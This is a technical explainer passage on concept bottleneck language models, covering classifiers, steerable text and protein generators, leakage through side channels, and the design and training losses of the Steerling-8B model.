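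The same edit can apply to every review at once. Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced" from their Yelp classifier because people in different places disagree about what is expensive. This switched 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive, including one that praised the lobster tails and complained about the price. A separate language model classified 2,162 of them (79%) as expressing the concept. In the others, something else may have caused the activation. Before the edit, the classifier had labeled about 98% of test reviews correctly, so many of the switches probably made a correct prediction wrong. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to rate the food regardless of price. Sun and colleagues call the edit "concept unlearning", which is a little strong because the encoder still detects complaints about price and the edit only stops the final layer from using them.

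### CB-LLM against ordinary fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues compared CB-LLM with standard fine-tuning of the same pretrained model. They did this for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, a newer model with 2 billion parameters. Each cell gives the concept classifier's accuracy, then the standard classifier's.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.1% / 94.6% | 90.7% / 91.5% | 95.9% / 96.1% |
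| Yelp reviews | 98.1% / 97.8% | 97.3% / 97.6% | 98.6% / 96.3% |
| News | 94.5% / 95.1% | 92.6% / 94.5% | 94.7% / 95.4% |
| Encyclopedia | 99.3% / 99.2% | 99.2% / 99.1% | 99.3% / 99.3% |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the concept classifier is within a percentage point of the standard classifier. It does nearly two points worse on news with GPT-2 and more than two points better on Yelp with Gemma 2. The Yelp gain is hard to attribute to the concepts, because standard Gemma 2 did worse there than the much smaller RoBERTa, which suggests that its fine-tuning went badly.

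These figures also overstate how well the concepts work, because the corrected labels reveal each training text's class. With uncorrected labels, the RoBERTa classifiers were about 1 point behind standard fine-tuning on the encyclopedia entries and 4.5 to 5 points behind on the rest. The uncorrected labels are noisier, so the true loss in performance from deciding through these concepts probably lies between the two sets of results.

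The human evaluation tested whether the explanations make sense to people. Each explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to a prediction, calculated as in the worked example. Crowd workers compared two explanations for the same text, one from CB-LLM and one from the baseline trained on Llama 3's labels. Half the responses favoured CB-LLM and about 29% favoured the baseline. The lead is clear but modest, and the baseline is weak. The workers were also judging how sensible each list looked, and an encoder that responded to the wrong words can still produce a sensible list.

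### Two earlier designs

Two designs from 2023 relied more heavily on large language models. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for every step except the final weighted sum. Each concept in their Text Bottleneck Models is a written question, such as how a review describes the variety of the menu, with a set of allowed answers and a guide to choosing among them. GPT-4 reads the review, picks out a supporting snippet and answers the question. Each answer is scored as +1, 0 or −1, and a linear model weighs the scores.

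GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, based on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the list contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review that praises both but finds the menu limited scores +1 on each concept, and so does a five-star review that praises everything. No choice of weights can separate the two reviews. The method shows GPT-4 such examples and asks for a concept that would separate them, such as "menu variety". It keeps the concept if adding it improves predictions on a sample of the training data. Thirty rounds yield at most 30 concepts.

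Ludan and colleagues generally used 250 training and 250 test examples per task, because every score requires a query. On three sentiment tasks the method averaged 89.6% accuracy, close to the 90.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks it averaged 74.5% to GPT-3.5's 82.3%, and on fake news it scored 75.5% to GPT-3.5's 95.0%. They suggest that sentiment divides easily into separate judgements about things such as food and service, while the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it, which a weighted sum of separate scores can't capture.

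The scores were also worse on fake news. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 89% of the time for the median restaurant concept, but only 55% for the median fake-news concept. For one concept called "Fact Checking", GPT-4 judged that texts could be checked even though it had no outside sources. The researchers also rated the concepts for six datasets and found that 25% were redundant and 15% just restated the question the classifier was meant to answer.

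Tan and colleagues' method, C3M, trains a concept layer as CB-LLM does, but with a mix of human and machine labels. It starts with restaurant reviews that people have labelled for food, ambience, service and noise. ChatGPT suggests more concepts, such as menu variety and waiting time, and fills in the missing labels for both old and new concepts. On the four original concepts, ChatGPT's labels matched the human labels only 69% to 79% of the time.

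To limit the damage from its errors, C3M trains on blends of two reviews:

blend = *m* × first review + (1 − *m*) × second review

where *m* is a random number of at least 0.5. The formula applies to the encoder's output, the concept labels and the star rating alike. A wrong machine label often reaches the model diluted by a human one.

The concept classifier, using RoBERTa and only human labels, predicted the star rating with 71.0% accuracy, against 71.4% for standard fine-tuning. Adding ChatGPT's labels reduced accuracy to 69.9% without blending but raised it to 72.9% with blending, just below the 73.1% that standard fine-tuning reached on the same enlarged data. Treating machine labels as equal to human ones therefore lowered accuracy, at least on a dataset that already had 1,755 reviews with human labels. On film reviews, where people had labelled only 100 for training, the extra data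 helped greatly even without blending.

### Where accuracy stands in 2026

More recent work covers harder tasks. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) tested the CT-CBM method on five text datasets. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) classified news stories using both their abstracts and photographs. The newest results, from November 2026, are in *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026), which adds small concept layers at several depths of an encoder. The final classifier receives only their activations.

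| Work | Task | Standard model | Concept classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhan and colleagues | News topics | 91.0% | 90.6% |
| Bhan and colleagues | Film genres | 91.7% | 92.7% |
| Bhan and colleagues | Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% |
| Moreau and colleagues | News, text with images | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | News topics | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Toxic comments (F1) | 0.716 | 0.708 |
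| Ranjbar and colleagues | 28 emotions (macro-F1) | 0.523 | 0.459 |

The first three rows use BERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters. With the larger DeBERTa, the loss on medical abstracts shrank from 6.0 to 2.6 points. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

Deciding through concepts now lowers a classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point or less on broad topics and simple sentiment. The drop is larger when classes are numerous, overlapping or technical. In emotion classification, it occurred mostly on the rare labels.

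Ranjbar and colleagues use no concept labels. Their model learns its own dimensions, and language models name them afterwards. Their results therefore show how much performance is lost when a decision passes through a small set of numbers that don't have to match concepts chosen in advance.

### Frozen or joint training

The encoder has to learn something about the task or its concepts before a developer freezes it. In emotion classification, Ranjbar and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.380 with a frozen encoder that had only general pretraining, and 0.459 when they trained the encoder together with the concept layers. When they fine-tuned the encoder on the emotions first and then froze it, they got 0.509, close to the standard model's 0.523. The same method gave 95.1% on news topics, slightly above standard fine-tuning.

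Researchers disagree about whether to train the concept layer and the final classifier together. Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave the best task scores and the best concept predictions on reviews. Moreau and colleagues write that joint training is best for the task, independent training is best for the concepts, and sequential training has the drawbacks of both. Their claim about sequential training can't be right for concept accuracy, because sequential and independent training train the concept layer in the same way.

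Sequential training seems the better default when people will rely on the concept names, because the class labels can't directly reshape the concepts. If it loses too much accuracy, joint training is worth trying, but the developer should then recheck the concepts against human labels.

### How many concepts, and how sparse

Bhan and colleagues' CT-CBM needed 12 to 19 concepts per dataset, while the versions of CB-LLM and C3M they tested used 41 to 78. CT-CBM ranks candidate concepts by how much they matter to an existing classifier and how easily a linear rule can detect them. It starts with enough concepts to cover 99% of the training texts, then adds more. At each step it also trains a version with a side channel. It stops and discards the side channel once the version without it performs at least 95% as well as the version with it.

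Concepts on the shorter lists were also predicted more accurately. On news topics with BERT, the F1 score for concepts was 0.745 for CT-CBM, 0.688 for C3M and 0.560 for CB-LLM. Part of that lead arises because CT-CBM tends to select concepts that are easy to detect, and the average leaves out the ones it rejected. CB-LLM was also at a disadvantage because its graded activations had to be converted into yes-or-no answers. Still, a short list of detectable concepts is more useful to a reader than a long list of doubtful ones, provided it covers the distinctions that matter. Correcting CT-CBM's concept predictions raised classification accuracy only slightly, from 90.6% to 91.8% on news and from 92.7% to 94.0% on film genres.

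A sparse final layer shortens explanations further with almost no loss of accuracy. In Sun and colleagues' GPT-2 and Gemma 2 classifiers, sparsity changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 points when the labels were corrected. The largest loss was 0.8 points, for GPT-2 on encyclopedia entries with uncorrected labels.

A linear layer can't represent a concept whose effect levels off or depends on another concept. Moreau and colleagues address the first problem by giving each concept a learned curve instead of a single weight. The model still sums the concepts' contributions, so a person can plot and read each curve. A general non-linear network could also capture interactions between concepts, but *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* argues that this makes the step from concepts to answer uninterpretable. There is a trade-off, because the X-ray models of Koh and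 colleagues responded better to corrections when this step was non-linear.

### Whether to query a language model for every text

A Text Bottleneck Model queries a large language model once per concept for every new text. With 30 concepts, a million reviews need 30 million queries. CB-LLM and C3M need no such queries after training, because the concept layer produces all the activations in a single pass through a small model. *ClinStructor* (2025), which works on clinical notes, falls between these approaches by extracting all its features in a single step. It criticises the repeated rounds of concept discovery in Text Bottleneck Models as too resource-intensive to scale.

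For a few hundred important documents, the queries may be worth paying for. The concepts are plain questions that an expert can reword without retraining the part that scores them, and each answer comes with a snippet to check. For large volumes, it makes more sense to train a small model on texts labeled by the large one, as Ludan and colleagues suggest. When there are too few examples to train a concept layer, the method in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) predicts the class directly from the similarity between the text and the concepts.

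### What remains opaque

The worked example shows exactly how "Overpriced" made the review negative, but not why its activation was 2.0. The encoder that produced that number has more than 100 million parameters and is as hard to understand as any other neural network, while the part a person can read has a few hundred weights. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a paper on image models, notes that all concept bottlenecks share this limitation. Because concept prediction is a black box, researchers have no systematic way to tell whether a model learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

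In an example from Bhan and colleagues, changing the word "stock" to "man" in a news story switched the prediction from business to sport. In the concept layer, an activation for "Acronyms/initials" replaced the one for "Financial terms related to money". This is more informative than the change of class alone and locates the fault in concept detection, but it doesn't explain why the encoder found initials in the edited text.

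Post-hoc tools can help identify what a concept tracks. Bhan and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to an activation, and average the results to find the words most associated with each concept. If "bill" and "charge" contribute as much to "Overpriced" as "expensive" does, the concept probably tracks any mention of price. In a Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 quotes a snippet as evidence for each score, but the quoted words may not have caused the score.

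## Adding a concept layer to a model that generates

Unlike a classifier, a model that generates text can't rely on a strict bottleneck, so it needs unlabelled units beside its concept layer. These units carry the information that the concepts leave out, but they can also learn the same concepts.

Ordinary training encourages a language model to represent concepts in its unlabelled units as well as its labelled ones, because concepts help to predict words. "Goal" is more likely in a text about sport than in one about banking, so the next-token loss falls when any unit, labelled or not, tracks the topic. The concept loss makes the "sport" unit accurate, but it doesn't make the output layer use that unit. A model can therefore detect sport almost perfectly while relying on its unlabelled units to predict sports words, in which case setting the "sport" activation to zero changes very little.

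### How CB-LLM trains a generator

Sun and colleagues build the generating version of CB-LLM from the pretrained model Llama 3 8B. At each token position, the concept layer and a parallel layer of unlabelled units take the hidden state as input, and a single linear output layer adds up their contributions to each logit. The concept layer sets negative activations to zero, as in the classifier.

The concept labels are the datasets' existing classes. Film reviews and Yelp reviews have two concepts each, positive and negative, while the news stories have four and the encyclopedia entries have 14. The concept loss is a cross-entropy over the concept units, which treats the concepts as mutually exclusive, so a story about the sale of a football club has to count as either business or sport.

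To keep the concepts out of the unlabelled units, Sun and colleagues add an adversary. This is a linear classifier that learns to predict the concept from the unlabelled units, while the unlabelled layer learns to produce values from which the classifier can only guess. They discard the classifier after training. The full loss is

total loss = concept loss + next-token loss + detection loss + entropy term + λ × weight penalty

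The detection loss measures the adversary's errors and trains the adversary. The entropy term trains the unlabelled layer. If *p_j* is the probability that the adversary gives to concept *j*, the entropy term is

sum over concepts of *p_j* log *p_j*

With four concepts, this is 0 when the adversary gives one concept 100% probability and about −1.39 when it gives each concept 25%. Minimising it therefore pushes the adversary's predictions towards a uniform distribution.

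The weight penalty is the classifier's elastic-net penalty, applied to the weights that connect concepts to tokens. It excludes the weights of the unlabelled units, so by itself it slightly favours passing information through those units. All the parts train together, which takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Detection, steering and fluency

Sun and colleagues tested detection by checking whether the most active concept unit matched the text's label. It matched for 94% to 99% of texts, within a percentage point of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to classify them. The activations also change as the model reads. In a review containing "zero complaints", they indicate neutral sentiment at "zero" and strongly positive sentiment after "complaints".

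To test steering, they set one concept's activation to 100 and the others to 0, then generated 100 tokens without a prompt. They used a separate RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class, and measured fluency by the text's perplexity under the original Llama 3 8B. In the table, chance is the success rate of a model that ignores its concept units, if every class is the target equally often.

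| Dataset | Chance | Steering, no adversary | Steering, with adversary | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuning | Perplexity, CB-LLM with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| News | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopedia | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

The adversary greatly improved steering but barely affected detection. Without it, the model detected the right concept 99.3% of the time on the encyclopedia entries but followed only 21% of the edits. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random, which fits the film reviews but not the encyclopedia entries, where 21% is three times chance.

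A fixed concept activation adds the same amount to a token's logit at every position. If the weight from "sport" to "coach" is 0.05, an activation of 100 adds 5 to the logit of "coach", which multiplies its odds by about 150 relative to a token whose weight is zero. Steering this way favors one topic's vocabulary by a constant amount, although the words already written also influence what follows. This is enough for a classifier to detect the topic, but it may work less well for a concept such as sarcasm, which has few characteristic words.

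The value of 100 is a choice, and extreme values can fail. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the released Yelp model and again got 95%. They had more trouble with their own concept-based generator, which controls four attributes of a review at once. They searched for concept values that the model's built-in classifiers would match to the requested attributes, but the search found values three to seven times as far from the training data as values that worked. The resulting text had the requested attributes about as often as chance, and some of it was just repeated words. A small network that predicted the average training values for each combination of attributes raised accuracy from about 42% to between 55% and 76%, depending on the base model.

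Sun and colleagues regard CB-LLM's perplexity as similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning, because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. But CB-LLM still seems to lose fluency, since perplexity doubled on Yelp reviews and rose by almost half on news. They repeated the experiment with Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and across all three base models CB-LLM had higher perplexity in ten of twelve comparisons, by a factor of up to 2.5. With Llama 3, the adversary caused little of the increase except on film reviews, where perplexity was 59 without it. Steering succeeded 86% to 93% of the time with Llama 2 and 62% to 85% with Mistral.

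### A chatbot with four concepts

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a chatbot on two datasets of toxic and ordinary conversations. Two of its four concepts describe the user's message as benign or harmful, and the other two describe the reply as benign or toxic. The message concepts are used to detect harmful messages, while a person can set the reply concepts by hand. On the test set, the chatbot classified 99.96% of messages correctly, and its replies followed the chosen setting 91% of the time.

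Detecting a harmful message does not make the reply safe. The developer has to add a rule, such as turning up the "benign reply" unit whenever the "harmful message" unit is active. Anyone who can edit the activations can also turn up the "toxic reply" unit. The 91% figure measures how well replies matched the setting, so it doesn't show how often the chatbot gave a toxic reply when set to be benign. The near-perfect detection score may fall when people disguise their requests, since the test messages resembled the training ones.

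### A protein model with 718 concepts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters, so a language model can learn from proteins as it does from text. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (2024), Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues trained such models from scratch with a concept layer, in sizes of 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. These are masked models, which learn by predicting a hidden quarter of the amino acids in a sequence from the rest. To change a protein, a user masks some of its amino acids and the model fills them in.

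The model first computes one hidden state that summarises the whole sequence, and from it predicts 718 concept activations. Each activation multiplies a learned concept embedding. A second network produces an unlabelled vector for each position, and a linear output layer combines this vector with the concepts to score the possible amino acids. The loss is

total loss = masked-token loss + α × concept loss + β × orthogonality loss

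The concept loss is the squared error in the activations, and it skips any concept a protein has no label for. The orthogonality loss is the absolute cosine similarity between the concept part and the unlabelled part, which is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Ismail and colleagues also use teacher forcing, which trains the output layer on true concept values, to reduce leakage.

To measure control, Ismail and colleagues compared the model with a concept layer to two conditional models of the same size, trained on the same data. One conditional model receives the concept values as extra input, and the other also learns to predict them. For each of 14 properties, they took 10,000 proteins with low values and 10,000 with high values, masked 5% of each sequence, and set the concept to its maximum or minimum. The concept layer moved the property in the intended direction nearly every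 time, and the average change was three times as large as with the conditional models.

Part of the concept model's lead over the simpler conditional model comes from how the masked amino acids were chosen. Positions were masked at random for the simpler model, but for the concept model and the second conditional model, the masked positions were those that most affected the concept. In a separate test on the 24-million-parameter concept model, choosing positions this way doubled the average change. The second conditional model is therefore a fairer comparison.

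A method built for a single property can still outperform a concept model on that property. Ismail and colleagues used their concept model to make siltuximab, an antibody drug, less water-repellent with at most five changes to its sequence. The model came second to one trained specifically for that property, but the concept model's designs stayed closer to natural proteins.

It is hard to determine how much the concept layer worsens perplexity, if at all. On a set of 10,000 antibodies, the 150-million-parameter concept model scored 3.20, against 2.97 for LBSTER, an ordinary model whose training recipe Ismail and colleagues followed. At 24 million parameters, the concept model scored 4.29 and LBSTER 8.20. The two larger concept models scored 2.48 and 2.50, better than the 3.41 and 3.01 of ESM2, another ordinary protein model. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the concept layer,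 but they show no sign that it makes perplexity much worse. The larger models predicted amino acids better than the smaller ones but didn't give better control.

### Why proteins suit the method

Some properties of a protein can be calculated exactly from its sequence. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of amino acids that are F, W or Y. A chain of 200 amino acids with 16 of these has an aromaticity of 8%. If an edit turns ten others into F, W or Y, the aromaticity rises to 13%. Training labels calculated this way contain no errors, and researchers can check an intervention without needing a classifier or a person to judge the output.

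This holds for only 14 of the 718 concepts. The other 704 come from database annotations, such as the protein's function or the organism it belongs to. The threefold gain in control is based only on those 14. Ismail and colleagues also tested two of the others by setting the concept for rice or for humans to ten times its maximum. A species classifier labeled most of the resulting sequences as rice or human proteins, which is the same kind of evidence Sun and colleagues have for news topics.

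Many of the 14 properties also suit a linear output layer unusually well, because they are sums or averages over amino acids. For example, a constant preference for F, W and Y raises aromaticity wherever in the chain they go. The learned weights mostly match the chemistry. For electric charge, they are negative for acidic amino acids and positive for basic ones. An exception is W, the heaviest amino acid, whose learned weight for molecular weight is negative. Ismail and colleagues suspect that a bias in the training data caused this.

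They also showed that a faulty concept can be detected from its weights. They trained a model with badly scaled aromaticity values, and its weights from aromaticity to the amino acids were close to zero. Editing the concept had no effect, as expected from those weights. CB-LLM's output layer can be checked in the same way, although it is harder to know what the weights for "business" should be than those for aromaticity.

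### How the adversary fails

CB-LLM's adversary is linear, so it can miss information that only a nonlinear classifier would detect. Suppose an unlabelled unit is +3 or −3 in sports texts, equally often, and 0 in all others. A linear classifier gains nothing from this unit, because the unit's average is 0 in both groups. But if the output layer gives the unit a weight of 1 for "goal" and −1 for "match", one of those words becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to neutral words, in every sports text. The unit then affects which sports words the model favours, and the adversary can't detect it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes the same weakness in methods that remove a concept linearly from a finished model, since a nonlinear probe can readily recover the concept.

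A nonlinear adversary doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while keeping a nonlinear adversary from predicting the author's race, as estimated from language and location. After training, the adversary's accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its hidden states. The new classifier predicted race with 56% accuracy, and 59.7% on new tweets. Without adversarial training, the accuracy was 64.5%.

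The network had learned to defeat the classifier it trained against, but a new classifier could still recover the remaining information. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, several adversaries at once, and more weight on the adversarial loss. Each helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely, and too much weight made the main task impossible to learn. An adversary with chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a side channel contains no concept information. CB-LLM's steering results show that the adversary helps, but measuring what remains would require new probes on the finished model's unlabelled units.

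### How the orthogonality penalty fails

The orthogonality penalty is simpler to train because it doesn't need an adversary, but it measures only the angle between the two parts, not the information they share. Suppose the concept part is (*a*, 0) and the unlabelled part is (0, *a*). These vectors are at right angles for every value of *a*, so the penalty is zero, yet the unlabelled part still copies the concept exactly. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that concept information can remain in the unlabelled part despite their penalty.

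A stricter version penalises correlation between the concept units and the unlabelled units across many examples. This would detect the copy, but not a nonlinear relationship. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested this penalty on image classifiers with side channels. They replaced each image's concept activations with those of another image chosen at random. If the model still gives the right answer, the side channel must be supplying it. Their datasets were the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals in 20 equal groups. The groups serve as the concepts.

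| Penalty on the side channel | Birds, own concepts | Birds, random concepts | CIFAR-100, own concepts | CIFAR-100, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 75% | 60% | 59% |
| Correlation | 79% | 61% | 60% | 59% |
| Whitening | 79% | 60% | 60% | 59% |
| Mutual information | 76% | 19% | 60% | 8% |

Whitening rescales the units so that none correlate. Neither whitening nor the correlation penalty had any effect on CIFAR-100, where the models did almost as well with random concepts as with their own. If the side channel held no information about the group, accuracy with random concepts would be at most 5%, because the concepts would match the right group only one time in 20.

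The mutual-information penalty came close to that limit. Mutual information also covers nonlinear relationships and is zero only when two variables are independent. But estimating it requires training another network. Reducing it also lowered accuracy, by three percentage points on the birds and, in a further test, from 72% to 67% on the knee X-rays.

### Whether to separate the two paths completely

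Separation is only an indirect way to make a model use its concepts. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary, because a side channel with no concept information can still determine the answer, and one full of concept information does no harm if the output doesn't depend on it. They prefer to penalise the difference between the model's predictions with and without the side channel's information about the input. This worked well on their image tasks, but a text generator needs its side channel for almost every word, so a strong penalty would probably ruin its fluency.

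Complete separation also causes a particular problem in language, because the meaning of a word depends on the topic. After "transfer", the next word is more likely to be "window" in a football story and "funds" in a banking story. The "sport" unit can raise the logit of "window", but it does so by the same amount after "transfer" as after "open the". To favour "window" only after "transfer", an unlabelled unit has to combine the topic with the previous word, but the penalties discourage it from encoding the topic. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, likewise argue that training a side channel to avoid concept information reduces its capacity.

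Making the unlabelled units independent of the concepts also limits interventions. If someone changes "sport" to "business", those units should ideally adjust too, but they can't. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a side channel that is correlated with the concepts without duplicating them. It models the two jointly, so editing a concept also updates the side channel according to their correlations. Madsen and colleagues keep a penalty (an independence loss) in Steerling-8B, and also randomly switch off parts of the residual during training so that the model relies on it less.

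The Llama 3 results suggest that a developer who only wants to detect concepts needs no penalty. For steering, even incomplete separation is clearly worth having. The penalty's strength is best set by measuring steering and fluency together, because the penalty's value can reach zero while the side channel still holds the concepts.

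## Pretraining a language model with a concept layer

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, with a concept layer from the first step. Sun and colleagues added their concept layer to a language model that was already trained, and the protein models that had one from the start predict only amino acids. Madsen and colleagues expected concept objectives to work best during pretraining, while the model is still forming its representations, because fine-tuning has to rearrange existing ones.

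They pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took 320 graphics processors about three weeks. They then trained it on 150 billion tokens in a shorter stage called mid-training, which used different settings and more mathematics and code. The concept labels came from Atlas.

### Filling in masked tokens

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model. During training, the software picks a random number *t* between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability *t*. The model predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the position where it is most confident, and repeats until the block is complete. Each position can use its whole block and all earlier blocks, but not later blocks.

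Madsen and colleagues prefer masked prediction to next-token prediction partly because a concept usually takes several words to express, and a masked model works on a block of words at once. If someone turns a concept up, the masked model can express it anywhere in the block, while a left-to-right model has to act on the next word.

Their other reason concerns explaining an output in terms of the prompt. One way to measure how much a prompt word mattered is to mask it and see how the output changes. Steerling-8B has learned to treat a mask as missing information, but an ordinary left-to-right model was not trained on masks, so the change in its output may be arbitrary.

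This last reason is the strongest, although it doesn't fully cover the method they use. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding. Both embeddings occur in training, but the blends between them never do. A concept layer doesn't need diffusion, and Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller left-to-right models with the same layer.

### Splitting the hidden state

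An ordinary model sends the hidden state *h* straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first splits *h*, which has 4,096 numbers, into three vectors of the same length and sends on their sum:

*h*′ = *K* + *U* + *R*

*K* is the part that comes from the known concepts, which are the 33,732 on the Atlas list. A small network, the detector, reads *h* and gives each concept an activation *a* between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a concept embedding *e*, and *K* is the sum of all the embeddings multiplied by their activations:

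*K* = *a*₁*e*₁ + *a*₂*e*₂ + …

The detector and the embeddings are separate sets of weights. The labels train the detector to recognize when a concept is present, but they don't specify which words that concept's embedding should promote.

*U* works the same way for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings are not set in advance. This is three times the number of known concepts. Madsen and colleagues also tried five times as many in a smaller model and saw no benefit. A full table of embeddings for the unlabelled concepts would hold about 415 million numbers, so they build it from two smaller tables that hold about 27 million. This limits *U* to 256 independent directions, while the hidden state has 4,096.

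*R* is the residual, which Madsen and colleagues define as whatever the concepts miss:

*R* = *h* − *K* − *U*

### One logit worked by hand

Suppose the model's input is "The judge dismissed the" followed by a mask, and we want to know why it gives "case" a logit of 3.7. The numbers below are made up, and all other known concepts have an activation of zero. The third column is the dot product of the concept embedding with the output layer's row for "case".

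| Part | Activation | Embedding · row for "case" | Adds to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court proceedings | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Legal terminology | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| News reporting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| **All known concepts** | | | **2.1** |
| **Unlabelled concepts** | | | **1.2** |
| **Residual** | | | **0.4** |
| **Logit** | | | **3.7** |

The parts add up exactly to the logit because the output layer is linear. Setting "court proceedings" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the logit for "case" by 1.35, to 2.35. The odds of "case" relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect then fall by a factor of about 3.9.

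A contribution to a single logit can still mislead, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If "court proceedings" adds 1.35 to the logit for "charges" as well as "case", it doesn't affect the choice between them. To explain a longer passage, Madsen and colleagues sum each concept's contributions over all tokens in a chunk and rank the totals.

### The four losses

The training objective is the sum of four losses, each with a weight of 1. In the table, *y* is 1 if a concept is on the chunk's label list and 0 if not, and *c* is the model's score for that concept in the chunk. *K** is the known part computed from the labels, with every listed concept at full strength and the others at zero. *K*₀ and *U*₀ contain the known and unlabelled parts for all *m* masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and *d* is 4,096.

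| Loss | Formula | What it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Token | average over masked positions of −log *p*(original token) | transformer, output layer, known concepts |
| Concept | average over known concepts of −[*y* log *c* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *c*)] | transformer, detector for known concepts |
| Reconstruction | average over masked positions of ‖*U* − (*h* − *K**)‖² | unlabelled concepts only |
| Independence | ‖*U*₀ᵀ*K*₀‖² / (*d*²(*m* − 1)) | unlabelled concepts only |

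The token loss is the standard objective of a masked language model, except that the output layer takes *h*′ as input. This loss does not affect the unlabelled concepts during training. The last two losses train them instead.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to supply what remains of *h* after subtracting the labelled concepts. If they did this perfectly and the detector agreed with the labels, the residual would be zero. If a chunk discusses tax law but Atlas missed it, *K** leaves tax law out, and the unlabelled concepts learn to represent it.

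The independence loss counteracts this by penalising correlation between the known and unlabelled parts. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is appropriate because the output layer is linear, and uncorrelated parts don't contribute the same information twice to a logit. This argument is reasonable for attribution but less so for control, because correlation penalties miss nonlinear relationships.

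The token loss probably shapes the transformer much more than the concept labels do, even though the losses are weighted equally. On held-out text, Steerling-8B's token loss was about 2.7 and its concept loss was 0.002. The concept loss is so small because it is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The size of a loss is only a rough guide to its effect on the model's parameters.

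### How a chunk's labels reach its tokens

Each label applies to a whole chunk, usually of about 150 tokens, while the model computes an activation for every token. To compare the two, Madsen and colleagues combine a concept's activations *a_t* over the chunk into one score:

*c* = 1 − ∏(1 − *a_t*)

If *a_t* is the probability that token *t* shows the concept, the product is the probability that no token does, and *c* is the probability that at least one does. A single token at 0.95 gives the chunk a score of 0.95 even if every other token is at zero. This suits a label that records only that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk.

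But 150 tokens at 0.02 each also give a score of 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.95. The concept loss is equally low in both cases, although no token shows the concept in the second. The formula treats the tokens as independent, so 150 weak activations count as 150 separate pieces of evidence, even if they all come from one guess about the passage's topic.

The loss prevents the model from keeping every concept faintly active everywhere. In a chunk without the label, it would heavily penalise 150 activations of 0.02, and a score below 1% requires an average activation below about 0.00007. The model therefore has to detect which chunks contain the concept, but it can spread the activation thinly across each of those chunks instead of placing it on the right words.

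Masking makes this worse, because the product includes only the masked tokens, which are the only ones the model predicts. With half the chunk masked, 75 activations of 0.02 give a score of 0.78, and with a tenth masked, 15 of them give 0.26. The same activations can therefore count as a hit or a miss depending on how much of the text is masked. The only word that expresses the concept, such as "landlord" in a chunk about housing law, may also be left unmasked, and the loss then still rewards a high activation on some other word.

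Concept scores for a whole chunk are therefore more trustworthy than those for a single word, and Madsen and colleagues report attributions by chunk. They also prepared about 400 million tokens with labels on individual tokens, which they used in mid-training to teach the model to respond to steering.

### Schedules for pretraining and mid-training

At the start of training, the detector's activations are nearly random, and an output layer that depended on them would learn slowly. Madsen and colleagues therefore begin with teacher forcing, replacing *K* with the labelled version *K**. This also reduces leakage, because the output layer doesn't receive the detector's activations, so the token loss can't train them to carry extra information. *K** is the same for every token in a chunk, so in a chunk about housing law, "the" gets the same concept labels as "landlord".

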